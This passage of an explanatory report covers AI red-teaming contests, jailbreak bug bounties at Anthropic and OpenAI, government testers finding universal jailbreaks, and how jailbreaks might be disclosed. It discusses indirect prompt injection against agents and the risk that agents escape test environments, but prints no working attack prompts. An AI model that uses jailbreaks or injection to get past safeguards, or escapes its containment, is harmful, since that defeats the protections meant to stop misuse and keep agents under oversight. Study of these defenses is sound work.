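The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena ran five more rounds between early 2026 and August. In October, Gray Swan followed it with IPI Black, a contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants attacked agents running in the same software that companies use in their products. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls IPI Black the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, and says the company sponsored it partly to improve future models and safeguards.

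Another Gray Swan contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from November 16 to 27. Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts, apparently for this contest alone. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but roughly three quarters of participants never broke a model. Success rates ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

In contests with capable agents, an agent that can hack might escape the test environment. Gray Swan has outsiders check whether its simulated environments can contain the agents, and it monitors what the agents do. Under its rules, a person must direct each agent, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is disqualified.

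Some contests exist at least partly to teach the participants. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) says the company wanted to educate people about indirect prompt injection and give them a safe place to try it. In August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched a $100,000 prompt injection game with fictional agents, and its *Agents of Chaos* (2026) promises that anyone who can type can play. Model developers probably learn less from attacks on fictional agents than from attacks on their own products, but they may later hire or invite the people who do well.

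### How attempts become tests and training data

A contest's raw records are full of near-duplicates and attacks that worked by luck, so the host has to sort them. In the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, then sampled up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario. This gave them 2,679 attacks they could rerun on any model.

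The 2025 agent contest produced a benchmark, which is a fixed set of attacks, in this case 4,700 of them. Most models, including models that had not been in the contest, broke their rules in nearly every scenario when attacked 10 to 100 times per scenario. A company can therefore use old attacks to quickly check whether a new model has inherited known weaknesses.

A company can also train on the successful attacks, ideally with generated variants of each one, as in the rapid-response method. Those attacks are then no longer a fair test, because the model may have learned to refuse those prompts without getting better at refusing others. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. But it gives each participating company all the attacks on that company's own models, and it drew the 2,679-attack benchmark from the same contest. A later model could score well on the benchmark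 items that came from those attacks simply because its developer had trained on them. New contests with new scenarios reduce this problem.

Governments want the data for similar reasons. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their techniques to each defense. CAISI plans to use the attacks from the first Arena to improve its own tests and to advise on the design of later contests.

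### Who may reuse the attacks

HackAPrompt's organizers published the contest's prompts, so any researcher can check their conclusions and any company can train on the data. Doing so carried little risk because the prompts produced a harmless phrase. However, the data aged quickly, since the models they targeted are long out of date.

After DEF CON 2023, the organizers planned to give researchers the prompts and answers within weeks and publish a dataset a year later. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* describes the result as a "semi-public" dataset of conversations, available from Humane Intelligence.

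Anthropic published the results of its demonstration and the general types of attack that worked, and said it would use what it found to improve its classifiers. It withheld the winning conversations for a good reason, since they contained detailed answers about chemical weapons. But without them, other developers can't test their own models against the same attacks, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's conclusion that only one of the four winners had a universal jailbreak.

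As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues give each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and give everything to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. They give the public the testing software and 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen but on no closed model.

The 95 attacks are fairly safe to publish, but for the same reason they are little use to anyone defending a closed model. The attacks that would help defenders most are also the most dangerous to publish. When the researchers tried the attacks from each model on the others, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks sampled from Qwen worked on Opus.

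Under this arrangement, the developer of a weaker closed model does not receive the attacks that broke Opus, although many of them would also work on its product. The two government institutes have the full data and could warn that developer. Companies could also agree to share, under an embargo, the strongest attacks they collect, which would protect more users than leaving each company to rediscover them.

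### Limits

Scoring and prizes influence which models contestants attack and how they write their prompts. In HackAPrompt, contestants made about 277,000 attempts on ChatGPT, which earned double points, and 228,000 on Flan-T5, a Google model with its own $2,000 prize. They made 56,000 on GPT-3, which the organizers had expected to be the most popular target, partly because it had weaker defenses than ChatGPT. Shorter prompts also scored higher, and prompts became shorter as the deadline approached, whereas a criminal has little reason to shorten a prompt that already works.

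Many contests make attacks easier than they would be in real life. In the first Arena, contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to one-step attacks. Participants in Anthropic's demonstration learned at once from a grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and patched the weaknesses they found. The demonstration therefore measured the classifiers without the rapid response meant to support them.

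The most capable attackers may stay away. Someone with a jailbreak likely to last for a year might gain more by keeping it than by handing it over for $20,000. Because contests are now frequent, even well-meaning experts have a reason to save a technique for the next one. A few people also account for many of the best finds. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and in four of the groups a single person had written every attack. If one of those people had not taken part, the contest might have missed the weakness their attacks exploited.

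The number of skilled attackers may also be falling. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack the latest systems, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan's online community has about 15,000 members, but he said membership would be falling if the company had not worked to keep people engaged. If attackers succeed less often from one year to the next, that could therefore be partly because different people entered.

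Passing a contest is weak evidence that a system is secure. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at random at the rate of Anthropic's demonstration, one per 3,700 hours of attacks. The chance that a test lasting T hours finds none is then:

P(none) = e^(−T/3,700)

Classifiers no better than the old ones would have about a 63% chance of lasting 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, roughly the length of the test that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers passed. A single success is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and Anthropic had other evidence that its new design was stronger. Still, a company would need about 11,000 hours without a universal jailbreak to reduce the chance of passing by luck to 5%.

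Results also carry over poorly to the next model. Of the benchmark attacks, 16% succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the first Arena, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new model resisted known attacks better, but nobody had yet tailored attacks to it. Contestants had not run out of ideas on the old models either, since the number of successful attacks on each was still rising at a fairly steady rate when the contest ended.

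### Harmless stand-in targets

Contest hosts have trouble choosing what output attackers should try to get from a model. If the output is dangerous, the host can't publish the winning conversations, but if it is harmless, like HackAPrompt's phrase, no company has tried to prevent it, so a successful attack reveals little about safeguards. An online essay, *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, proposes that companies publicly commit to keeping their models from producing something harmless, such as pictures of the company's chief executive kissing an elephant or stories about Victorian England, and then let the public try to make them do it.

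The stand-in would have to be about as hard to defend as the company's real targets, and the company would have to put the same effort into defending it. Success on one should also predict success on the other. A banned swear word would fail these conditions because a simple filter could catch it. The elephant might fail too, so the essay suggests a broader target or several at once.

The author wants an independent organization to run the platform and publish the results, and would let participants keep their methods secret. Otherwise, the author argues, a company could patch each technique as it came in and appear to have its model under control. Most contests have a different purpose. Under this proposal, the company would learn that its safeguards had failed, but not necessarily how, and would have nothing to train on.

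One commenter objected that companies should work on real threats rather than waste effort on invented ones. The author replied that a company that can stop its model from saying one thing is better able to stop it from saying another. This is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence for it. Another commenter suggested using instructions for making drugs or bombs that are already available online, since companies do try to block those. The author agreed that this can be useful but thought it would embarrass companies less, because they could point out that the information was already public.

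Blocking a harmless stand-in topic would also inconvenience honest users, such as history students asking about Victorian England, so a company would probably want to block it only in a separate demonstration version. Anthropic could do this fairly easily, because it trains its classifiers from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. It could write a list for the stand-in topic, invite attacks and publish every conversation that got past the classifiers.

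Such a test would cover the classifiers but not the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests. It might also count jailbreaks that would be little use to a real attacker, because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. The weakened model might still write a passable Victorian story but get the chemistry of a nerve agent wrong.

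## How do jailbreak bounties work, and what have they found?

A company that runs a jailbreak bounty pays outsiders for working attacks, as contest hosts do, but it usually vets participants first and forbids them to reveal what they find. A participant who spends a month on failed attempts generally gets nothing.

### From excluding jailbreaks to paying for them

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, offering up to $20,000 for security flaws in its software. Participants found 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023). Jailbreaks did not qualify. OpenAI asked people to report problems with a model's behavior through a separate form, on the grounds that such problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security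 flaws*). This reason is less convincing now that companies can patch many jailbreaks by retraining a classifier.

Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks before OpenAI did. By August 2024 it had an invitation-only program for safety problems in its released models, run with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. That month it also offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* explains that participants would attack an unreleased safeguard system, and that a jailbreak would count as universal if it got answers to a set number of harmful questions. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) notes that Anthropic had signed voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws.

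Anthropic began a second round in May 2025, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The company again asked hunters to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed, this time ones it needed to meet its own safety standard for more capable models. The top award rose to $25,000. The program later became permanent, and by May 2026 Anthropic was offering up to $35,000, but only for jailbreaks that revealed detailed information about biological threats.

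OpenAI first offered to pay for jailbreaks in July 2025. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) promised $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical weapons, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the test to five biology questions and kept the $25,000 award, but also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced these one-off offers with a standing private program and doubled the award to $50,000.

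| Program | Target | Top award |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers against weapons misuse | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, five biology questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Live classifiers, a set of biology questions | $35,000 |
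| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models, biology | $50,000 |

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March, for problems such as agents that follow instructions hidden by a third party, leaks of the company's confidential information and ways of evading account bans. The journalist Tom Quinn put the top award at $7,500. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, giving as examples those that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine, and directs people who want to hunt for more serious ones to its private campaigns. It may pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

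OpenAI's standing private program covers biology, so someone who finds a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on one of its models apparently has no fixed award to claim. Anthropic has a HackerOne program for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but did not mention payment in its announcement.

Other developers offered less. In a July 2025 comparison of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks. Google accepted reports of several kinds of attack on its models but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security flaws. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu had no program. In 2026 Google still did not pay for reports of outputs that break its content rules, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The most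 it paid for any flaw in an AI product was $20,000.

### Entry, grading and secrecy

Both companies choose who may take part. For its first biology bounty, OpenAI invited people from a list of trusted testers and asked other applicants for their affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and gives accepted applicants free use of a copy of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers as the public version.

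The companies also grade submissions differently. OpenAI's top award requires one prompt that gets answers to every question in a fresh conversation, though OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a sliding scale, in which staff score the answers' detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and the company alone decides what counts. A hunter whose jailbreak works on every question can therefore still not know whether it will earn $35,000 or much less.

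Participants in both companies' programs sign NDAs. Anthropic lets them say that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need its permission to describe a jailbreak, even one it has fixed, or to reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers or the names of other participants. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything more. Under these terms, participants give up most of the credit for a jailbreak when they sell it.

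Anthropic uses the program to find new jailbreaks and to test whether its monitoring detects the hunters' attacks. It also wants the program to be the one official channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already circulating. Failed attempts can help test the monitoring, although Anthropic doesn't pay for them.

Security flaws can pay far more than jailbreaks. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that OpenAI raised its maximum award for them from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026, OpenAI added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000, almost three and a half times the top award for a biology jailbreak. Only exceptional findings qualify for that much, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT has a base award of up to $30,000, so a universal biology jailbreak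 can pay more than most serious software flaws.

### What the hunters found

Anthropic's 2024 trial produced no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, but its classifiers were too strict to use in a product, which also made them harder to get past. The test of Anthropic's redesigned classifiers, published in January 2026, is more informative because those classifiers rarely blocked harmless requests. According to CNAS, testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found some jailbreaks that were not universal.

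Anthropic and Gray Swan ran another bounty before the release of Fable 5, this time for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. Participants had to get the model to complete realistic offensive tasks from start to finish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports about 100,000 attempts in the public part, which the company thinks took on the order of 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two narrow ones succeeded on simpler tasks that defenders might also carry out, but each had to be tailored to its task.

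Participants in the public competition, though, attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Only the vetted participants in a smaller private competition attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic lists other limits. Hunters could not automate their attacks through the company's programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, and the private competition was brief.

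Professional testers got somewhat further. Trajectory Labs, a security company, found a strategy that got Opus 4.8, again with safeguards like Fable's, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The strategy was not universal, and adapting it to the final safeguards took five days. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could retry and break a task into pieces, as a real attacker might. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

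Much less is public about OpenAI's biology bounties. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a higher award and an extension of the program but did not say how many people had taken part, how long they had spent or whether anyone had won.

### How quickly government testers succeed

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute were much faster, taking six hours in April 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including ones that required an agent to take many steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

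The institute kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, often within hours, and some allowed long tasks such as developing exploits. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's skill on public hacking benchmarks, so an attacker would lose little by using them.

The institute's result for Fable 5 was weaker. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. Anthropic's system card does not call this jailbreak universal. The institute was still working on the jailbreak when Fable 5 launched, and it warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the testing took.

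These testers have advantages that bounty hunters lack. OpenAI let them watch its safeguards at work on GPT-5.6 and showed them the exact wording of its rules. In earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI also gave the institute versions of its models with some protections removed, and switched off individual safeguards so testers could study the rest. Someone who can see why an attack failed can correct it much faster than someone who sees only a refusal.

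Skill and practice matter as well. The institute has a permanent team that has attacked one model after another for years, and it pays its staff whether or not they succeed. But speed also depends on the safeguards. Davies says the same team needs about 30 minutes for some developers' models and five hours for others.

### What "none found" can show

The bounty counted complete cyberattack tasks, while much of the institute's early success in its tests of Fable 5 was with single answers. The seemingly conflicting results are both consistent with safeguards that sometimes let through parts of an attack but usually stop a complete one.

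The formula for the chance of passing a contest by luck also applies to bounties. If hunters find one universal jailbreak every H hours on average, their chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is below 5% when H is less than about 330. The public bounty is therefore good evidence that people like its participants would need more than about 330 hours on average to find one, but that average could be 400 hours or 40,000.

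The perfect record of Fable 5 itself in the private competition is much weaker evidence. Participants in the public part made about 100 attempts an hour. At that pace, the 2,000 private submissions would have taken about 20 hours, and the same calculation gives a minimum of only about seven hours per jailbreak. Private submissions may have taken longer to prepare, but the evidence is still weak.

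A hundred thousand attempts can also involve far fewer than a hundred thousand different ideas. One hundred attempts an hour is one every 36 seconds, so many were probably small changes to a prompt that had just failed.

A bigger problem is that H depends on who is attacking. If bounty hunters had been as fast as the institute was with GPT-5.5, they would almost certainly have found something within 100 hours. A criminal group probably falls somewhere between the bounty hunters and the institute. It cannot see the classifiers' verdicts, but it can automate its attacks, work for months and ignore the contest's rules. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. It does not claim that a failed search proves its safeguards unbreakable.

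### Report, publish or sell

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to the company, publish it, sell it elsewhere or keep it for later. Reporting may bring money but little recognition, because of the NDA. Publishing brings attention and perhaps a job, but the company will probably patch the technique soon. Members of a private bounty who publish also break their agreement. A criminal buyer might pay more than the company, but the seller risks being prosecuted and harming other people.

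Companies other than the developers also buy jailbreaks legally. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a bounty program that pays for jailbreaks and prompt injections in other companies' models, with the amount based on severity. 0DIN catalogs the attacks it collects and runs them against each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0DIN had finished testing.

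These counts support Anthropic's view that its safeguards have improved, but 0DIN has a commercial interest in them. Hall's article advertises a scanner that 0DIN sells for testing models against known attacks. The counts are also hard to interpret because Hall does not say what each jailbreak got the model to do. Another outside tester, whom Anthropic does not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful cyber requests to Fable 5, and none worked. Both findings could be right if 0DIN's 11 jailbreaks produced less dangerous answers or were not public.

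Whether a bounty is worth pursuing depends on the cost of the search. If finding a jailbreak costs C dollars and the award is A dollars, a hunter breaks even when the chance of winning is:

q = C/A

The table assumes a cost of $14,000, FAR.AI's estimate of the minimum for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Free access to the model lowers the hunter's cost, and the last column assumes, for illustration, a saving of $6,000.

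| Award | Chance needed if the search costs $14,000 | Chance needed if it costs $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 56% | 32% |
| $35,000 | 40% | 23% |
| $50,000 | 28% | 16% |

When OpenAI doubled its award, it therefore also halved the chance of success that a hunter needs to break even. Even so, 28% is high, given that most people who tried to jailbreak the target failed. The hunter needs a still higher chance if OpenAI pays less than the maximum or the search costs more than the minimum. FAR.AI's estimate also covers several kinds of harm, so a jailbreak for biology alone could cost more or less.

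Competition lowers each hunter's expected earnings when only the first to succeed gets paid, as in OpenAI's offers of 2025 and April 2026. Suppose five equally good hunters each spend $14,000 and one of them is certain to win $25,000. Each has a 20% chance of winning, which is worth $5,000, so each loses $9,000 on average. The company gets $70,000 worth of searching for $25,000.

People who take part anyway may enjoy the work, have spare time or want to build a reputation. Others give up. After nobody succeeded in the private competition on Fable 5, Anthropic began paying the participants by the hour, partly to keep them engaged. Hourly pay costs more than a bounty when testers find nothing, but it leads them to search more thoroughly.

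### Who gains from a bounty

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) presents an economic model of bounties for ordinary software, in which ethical hackers and criminals race to find a severe flaw. The vendor first chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for a report. Then everyone decides how hard to search, and only the first finder gains anything. An ethical hacker who finds the flaw first gets the bounty and some reputation, while a criminal gets its black-market value or a ransom.

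A bounty makes ethical hackers search harder, so they more often find flaws before malicious hackers do. The vendor trades some of its risk of a very expensive attack for a smaller, predictable payment. Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a bounty raises the vendor's expected profit whenever the vendor finds it worthwhile to offer one. The vendor also gains if hackers privately report flaws they would otherwise have published without warning.

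If searching is equally costly for both sides, the best bounty for the vendor is:

p = ½(L + W − r) − c(m + n)(m + n − 1)/(2mK)

L is the vendor's loss if a criminal finds the flaw first, W is what the criminal expects to make from it, and r is the value of the reputation an ethical hacker gains. There are n ethical hackers and m criminals, c measures the cost of searching, and K is the probability that the software is released with a severe flaw. The vendor should offer a larger bounty when it would lose more from an attack or criminals would earn more from one. The second term reduces the bounty when many ethical hackers are competing or when the software probably has no severe flaw left.

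Each extra dollar's worth of reputation lowers the best bounty by 50 cents. Suppose the right to publish a jailbreak is worth $10,000 to its finder. By the formula, a company that takes this right away with an NDA should raise its payment by $5,000, which still leaves the finder $5,000 worse off and with less reason to search.

The model also helps explain why companies invite so few people. Each additional participant makes the others less likely to win, so they put in less effort. Gal-Or and colleagues find that a private program should invite fewer ethical hackers than the number of criminals the vendor expects to face. They also warn that automated tools can flood a program with poor or duplicate reports that staff have to check. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) extends their model to the measures bounty platforms take against such spam.

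Gal-Or and colleagues' model fits jailbreaks imperfectly. It assumes that a criminal who exploits a flaw alerts the vendor, which then fixes it, so a flaw is useful to a criminal only once. But misuse of a chatbot can look like an ordinary conversation, and several people might use the same jailbreak for months. A bounty hunter who finds the jailbreak after them would still help the company by reporting it, but Anthropic offers its award only for novel jailbreaks.

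The formula also counts only the vendor's own losses. If someone used a jailbroken model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the vendor, which might never pay for much of the harm. The bounty that maximizes the vendor's profit would be lower than the one that is best for everyone else. This is a stronger argument for higher awards than the comparison with security bounties, because data breaches and stolen accounts directly hurt a company and its customers.

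Private reporting keeps a flaw from criminals while the vendor works on a fix, but it can also hurt customers, who might have taken precautions if they had known. In the basic version of the model, a vendor with a bounty releases its software earlier than it would without one, because outsiders will catch some of what its own testers missed. Gal-Or and colleagues caution that this may not hold for real companies, and they recommend using bounties to supplement internal testing, not replace it.

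### Low payments and secret grading

The Effective Altruism Forum essay makes the main public case against the current programs. Its author counted six rewards in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty since July 2025, some months before the company announced the program. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people may know about the program or that the company may reject valid reports to save money. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

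These figures are weak evidence about jailbreaks, which that program excludes, but they show that an advertised maximum can differ from what bounty hunters usually receive. OpenAI has since raised its awards for biology jailbreaks and security flaws, and in November 2026 it promised to top up recent security payments that would have been larger under the new rates. It has not announced a similar increase for the Safety Bug Bounty.

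The author also objects to a rule that a flaw must work at least half the time, because a terrorist would need only one success. OpenAI's announcement applies that threshold to attacks in which a third party hijacks a user's agent. The threshold is easier to defend for those attacks, since staff who cannot reproduce an attack will struggle to fix it or confirm that a fix works. For a jailbreak that yields help with weapons, the author is right that a low success rate is not very reassuring.

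The essay also proposes that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, make it easier for people without credentials to join, and use language models to sort submissions so that more people can take part. It recommends that companies study whether their bounties do any good, and its author admits that the bounties might make a negligible difference.

Companies have reasons for some of the secrecy. A rubric for grading answers about biological weapons would have to describe a correct and complete answer, so publishing it could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Hunters who knew the test questions in advance could also prepare attacks that worked on those and little else. Anthropic said that initially limiting its program to invited researchers would let it refine the process and give them timely, constructive feedback.

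None of this prevents a company from publishing how many reports it received, how many it paid for and how much it paid. Anthropic has also explained part of its grading by publishing a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, with four criteria and worked examples. The examples include how the same finding scores lower once other tools can do the same thing. A bounty hunter could use the scale to predict roughly how Anthropic would rate a report. A biology scale could set out similar criteria, such as how many questions a technique works on and how much skill it takes to use, without revealing the questions or the answers.

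## What may someone who finds a jailbreak disclose, and to whom?

What a finder may disclose depends mainly on where they report the jailbreak. Anyone who reports a cyberattack jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's open channel may publish it once they and the company have agreed on the timing. Someone who submits a biology jailbreak to Anthropic's bounty program may not describe it without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Someone who emails a jailbreak to SpaceXAI has signed no agreement and may never get a reply. Critics of these inconsistent rules usually want AI companies to adopt the ones that security researchers and software companies developed for disclosing software flaws.

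### How software security settled on coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can tell everyone or only the vendor. Telling everyone lets customers protect themselves and pushes the vendor to act, but it also alerts criminals who did not know about the flaw. If the finder tells only the vendor, the vendor can ignore the report while other people discover the same flaw.

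Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as the result of a long struggle between researchers and vendors. Its oldest institution is CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that has accepted reports since 1988. CERT/CC coordinates a fix among the affected vendors, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory once the fix is out. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and no vendor could suppress a finding indefinitely. During an embargo, the finder could still warn other affected parties in private.

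An embargo becomes harder to keep as more people learn the secret. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls the first attempt to coordinate a disclosure among very many companies. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The vendors wrote patches that did not point straight to the flaw, and Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public until people had installed them. Thirteen days after the patches came out, a company called Matasano accidentally published a blog post that revealed the flaw.

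The embargo on flaws in the web programming language PHP broke down in October 2026. Three groups had reported related problems between August 11 and September 18. On October 20 the flaws' official identifiers leaked, so PHP's maintainers moved the release up by a day, and half an hour later one of the finders mistakenly posted a video of the attack. The next morning Chainguard, a distributor that had received the patch in confidence, shipped it more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended this by saying that attacks were already under way, but the PHP Foundation said it had found no working public exploit.

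Lorenc also said that after one researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, his team used a frontier AI model to find the same flaws that night. Moussouris concludes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." If she is right, finders now have to be careful even about saying that they have found something.

Bug bounties have also weakened the old compromise, because many now require an NDA with no end date. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one just to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when the organization might not pay.

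### What a deadline achieves

A finder who promises to publish on a fixed date gives the vendor a reason to patch the jailbreak quickly. But if the vendor misses the date, criminals could get a working attack. A simple calculation shows when that risk is worth taking.

Let s be the daily amount of misuse while only a few people know about a jailbreak, and b the daily amount once anyone can read about it. If the finder waits for as long as the company likes and the fix takes T days, the total misuse is sT. Suppose instead that the finder sets a deadline of D days. The company meets it on the last day with probability q, and otherwise finishes w days late, after publication. The expected misuse is then:

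sD + (1 − q)bw

The deadline reduces misuse if:

T − D > (1 − q) × (b/s) × w

The left side is the number of days the deadline saves. The right side grows with the chance of a missed deadline, the factor by which publication multiplies misuse, and the length of the overrun.

As an invented example, suppose a company would take 180 days to patch a jailbreak if left alone. Given 90 days before the jailbreak is published, it finishes on time in nine cases out of ten and is otherwise 10 days late, so the jailbreak is public and unpatched for one day on average. If publication multiplies misuse by 50, that day brings as much misuse as 50 days without publication, and the deadline is worthwhile because it saves 90 such days. If publication multiplies misuse by 500, as it might for a technique that gives amateurs help with weapons, that day brings as much misuse as 500 days without publication,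 and the deadline does more harm than good.

The finder can also threaten to publish only an outline. If the outline multiplied misuse by only 5, the right side would fall to 5 days. A company might take that threat less seriously, but even if it met the deadline only half the time, the right side would rise to just 25 days.

A 90-day deadline would be too long for most jailbreaks in hosted models, because a company that tries can often retrain a classifier within days. Deadlines are more useful when a company would otherwise do nothing, provided that it responds quickly once the jailbreak is published. They help little with open-weight models, because old copies stay in use and w has no limit. The calculation also treats every day of misuse as equally harmful, which fits biological weapons poorly, since one success could do more harm than years of failed attempts.

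### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

The same jailbreak often works on models from several companies. Software has the same problem when many products share a component, and CERT/CC exists partly to deal with it. But an AI company that receives a report has a competitive reason not to help its rivals, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers pass reports on to one another. The finder therefore has to contact each company separately. Several AI researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws that affected multiple developers, and the answer was often a series of different forms.

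Telling more companies makes a leak more likely. If each of n parties has an independent chance p of leaking before the embargo ends, the chance of at least one leak is:

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking the details, telling five developers carries about a 10% risk of a leak, and telling 40 organizations about 55%. The embargo for a jailbreak can be smaller and shorter than for a flaw like the one in PHP, because only the companies that run the affected models need the details, and each can protect all its users at once.

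Even after a fix, jailbreaks are harder to disclose safely than software flaws. A software advisory normally describes a flaw that no longer exists for anyone who has updated. A jailbreak patch blocks the reported technique and most close variations, but a published description could still help someone find a variation that works. Companies and finders would have to agree on what counts as fixed. They might, for example, consider a jailbreak fixed if an independent tester can't revive it within a set number of hours.

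A jailbreak prompt is also easy to reuse because anyone can paste it into a chatbot, whereas turning a description of a software flaw into a working exploit may take considerable skill. Evidence that a jailbreak works can itself be dangerous. For example, a convincing report about chemical weapons includes instructions the safeguards should have blocked. When a model produces sexual images of children, possessing the evidence can be a crime, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this.

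### Full details, an outline or nothing

Full publication lets outsiders check whether a company has described a jailbreak honestly. It lets every developer test its own models, including small companies that an embargo would have left out. It also gives researchers real attacks to build defenses against. A trusted intermediary could provide most of these benefits without telling criminals, by giving the prompt to developers, governments and vetted researchers. Full publication is easiest to defend when every affected model has been patched or withdrawn, or when the company has refused to act and the jailbreak does little harm.

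An outline of a jailbreak might include the general type of attack, the affected models, the kinds of request it unlocked, and the dates of the report and the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favor roughly this level of disclosure. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let finders describe their work at a high level after a fix or an agreed period.

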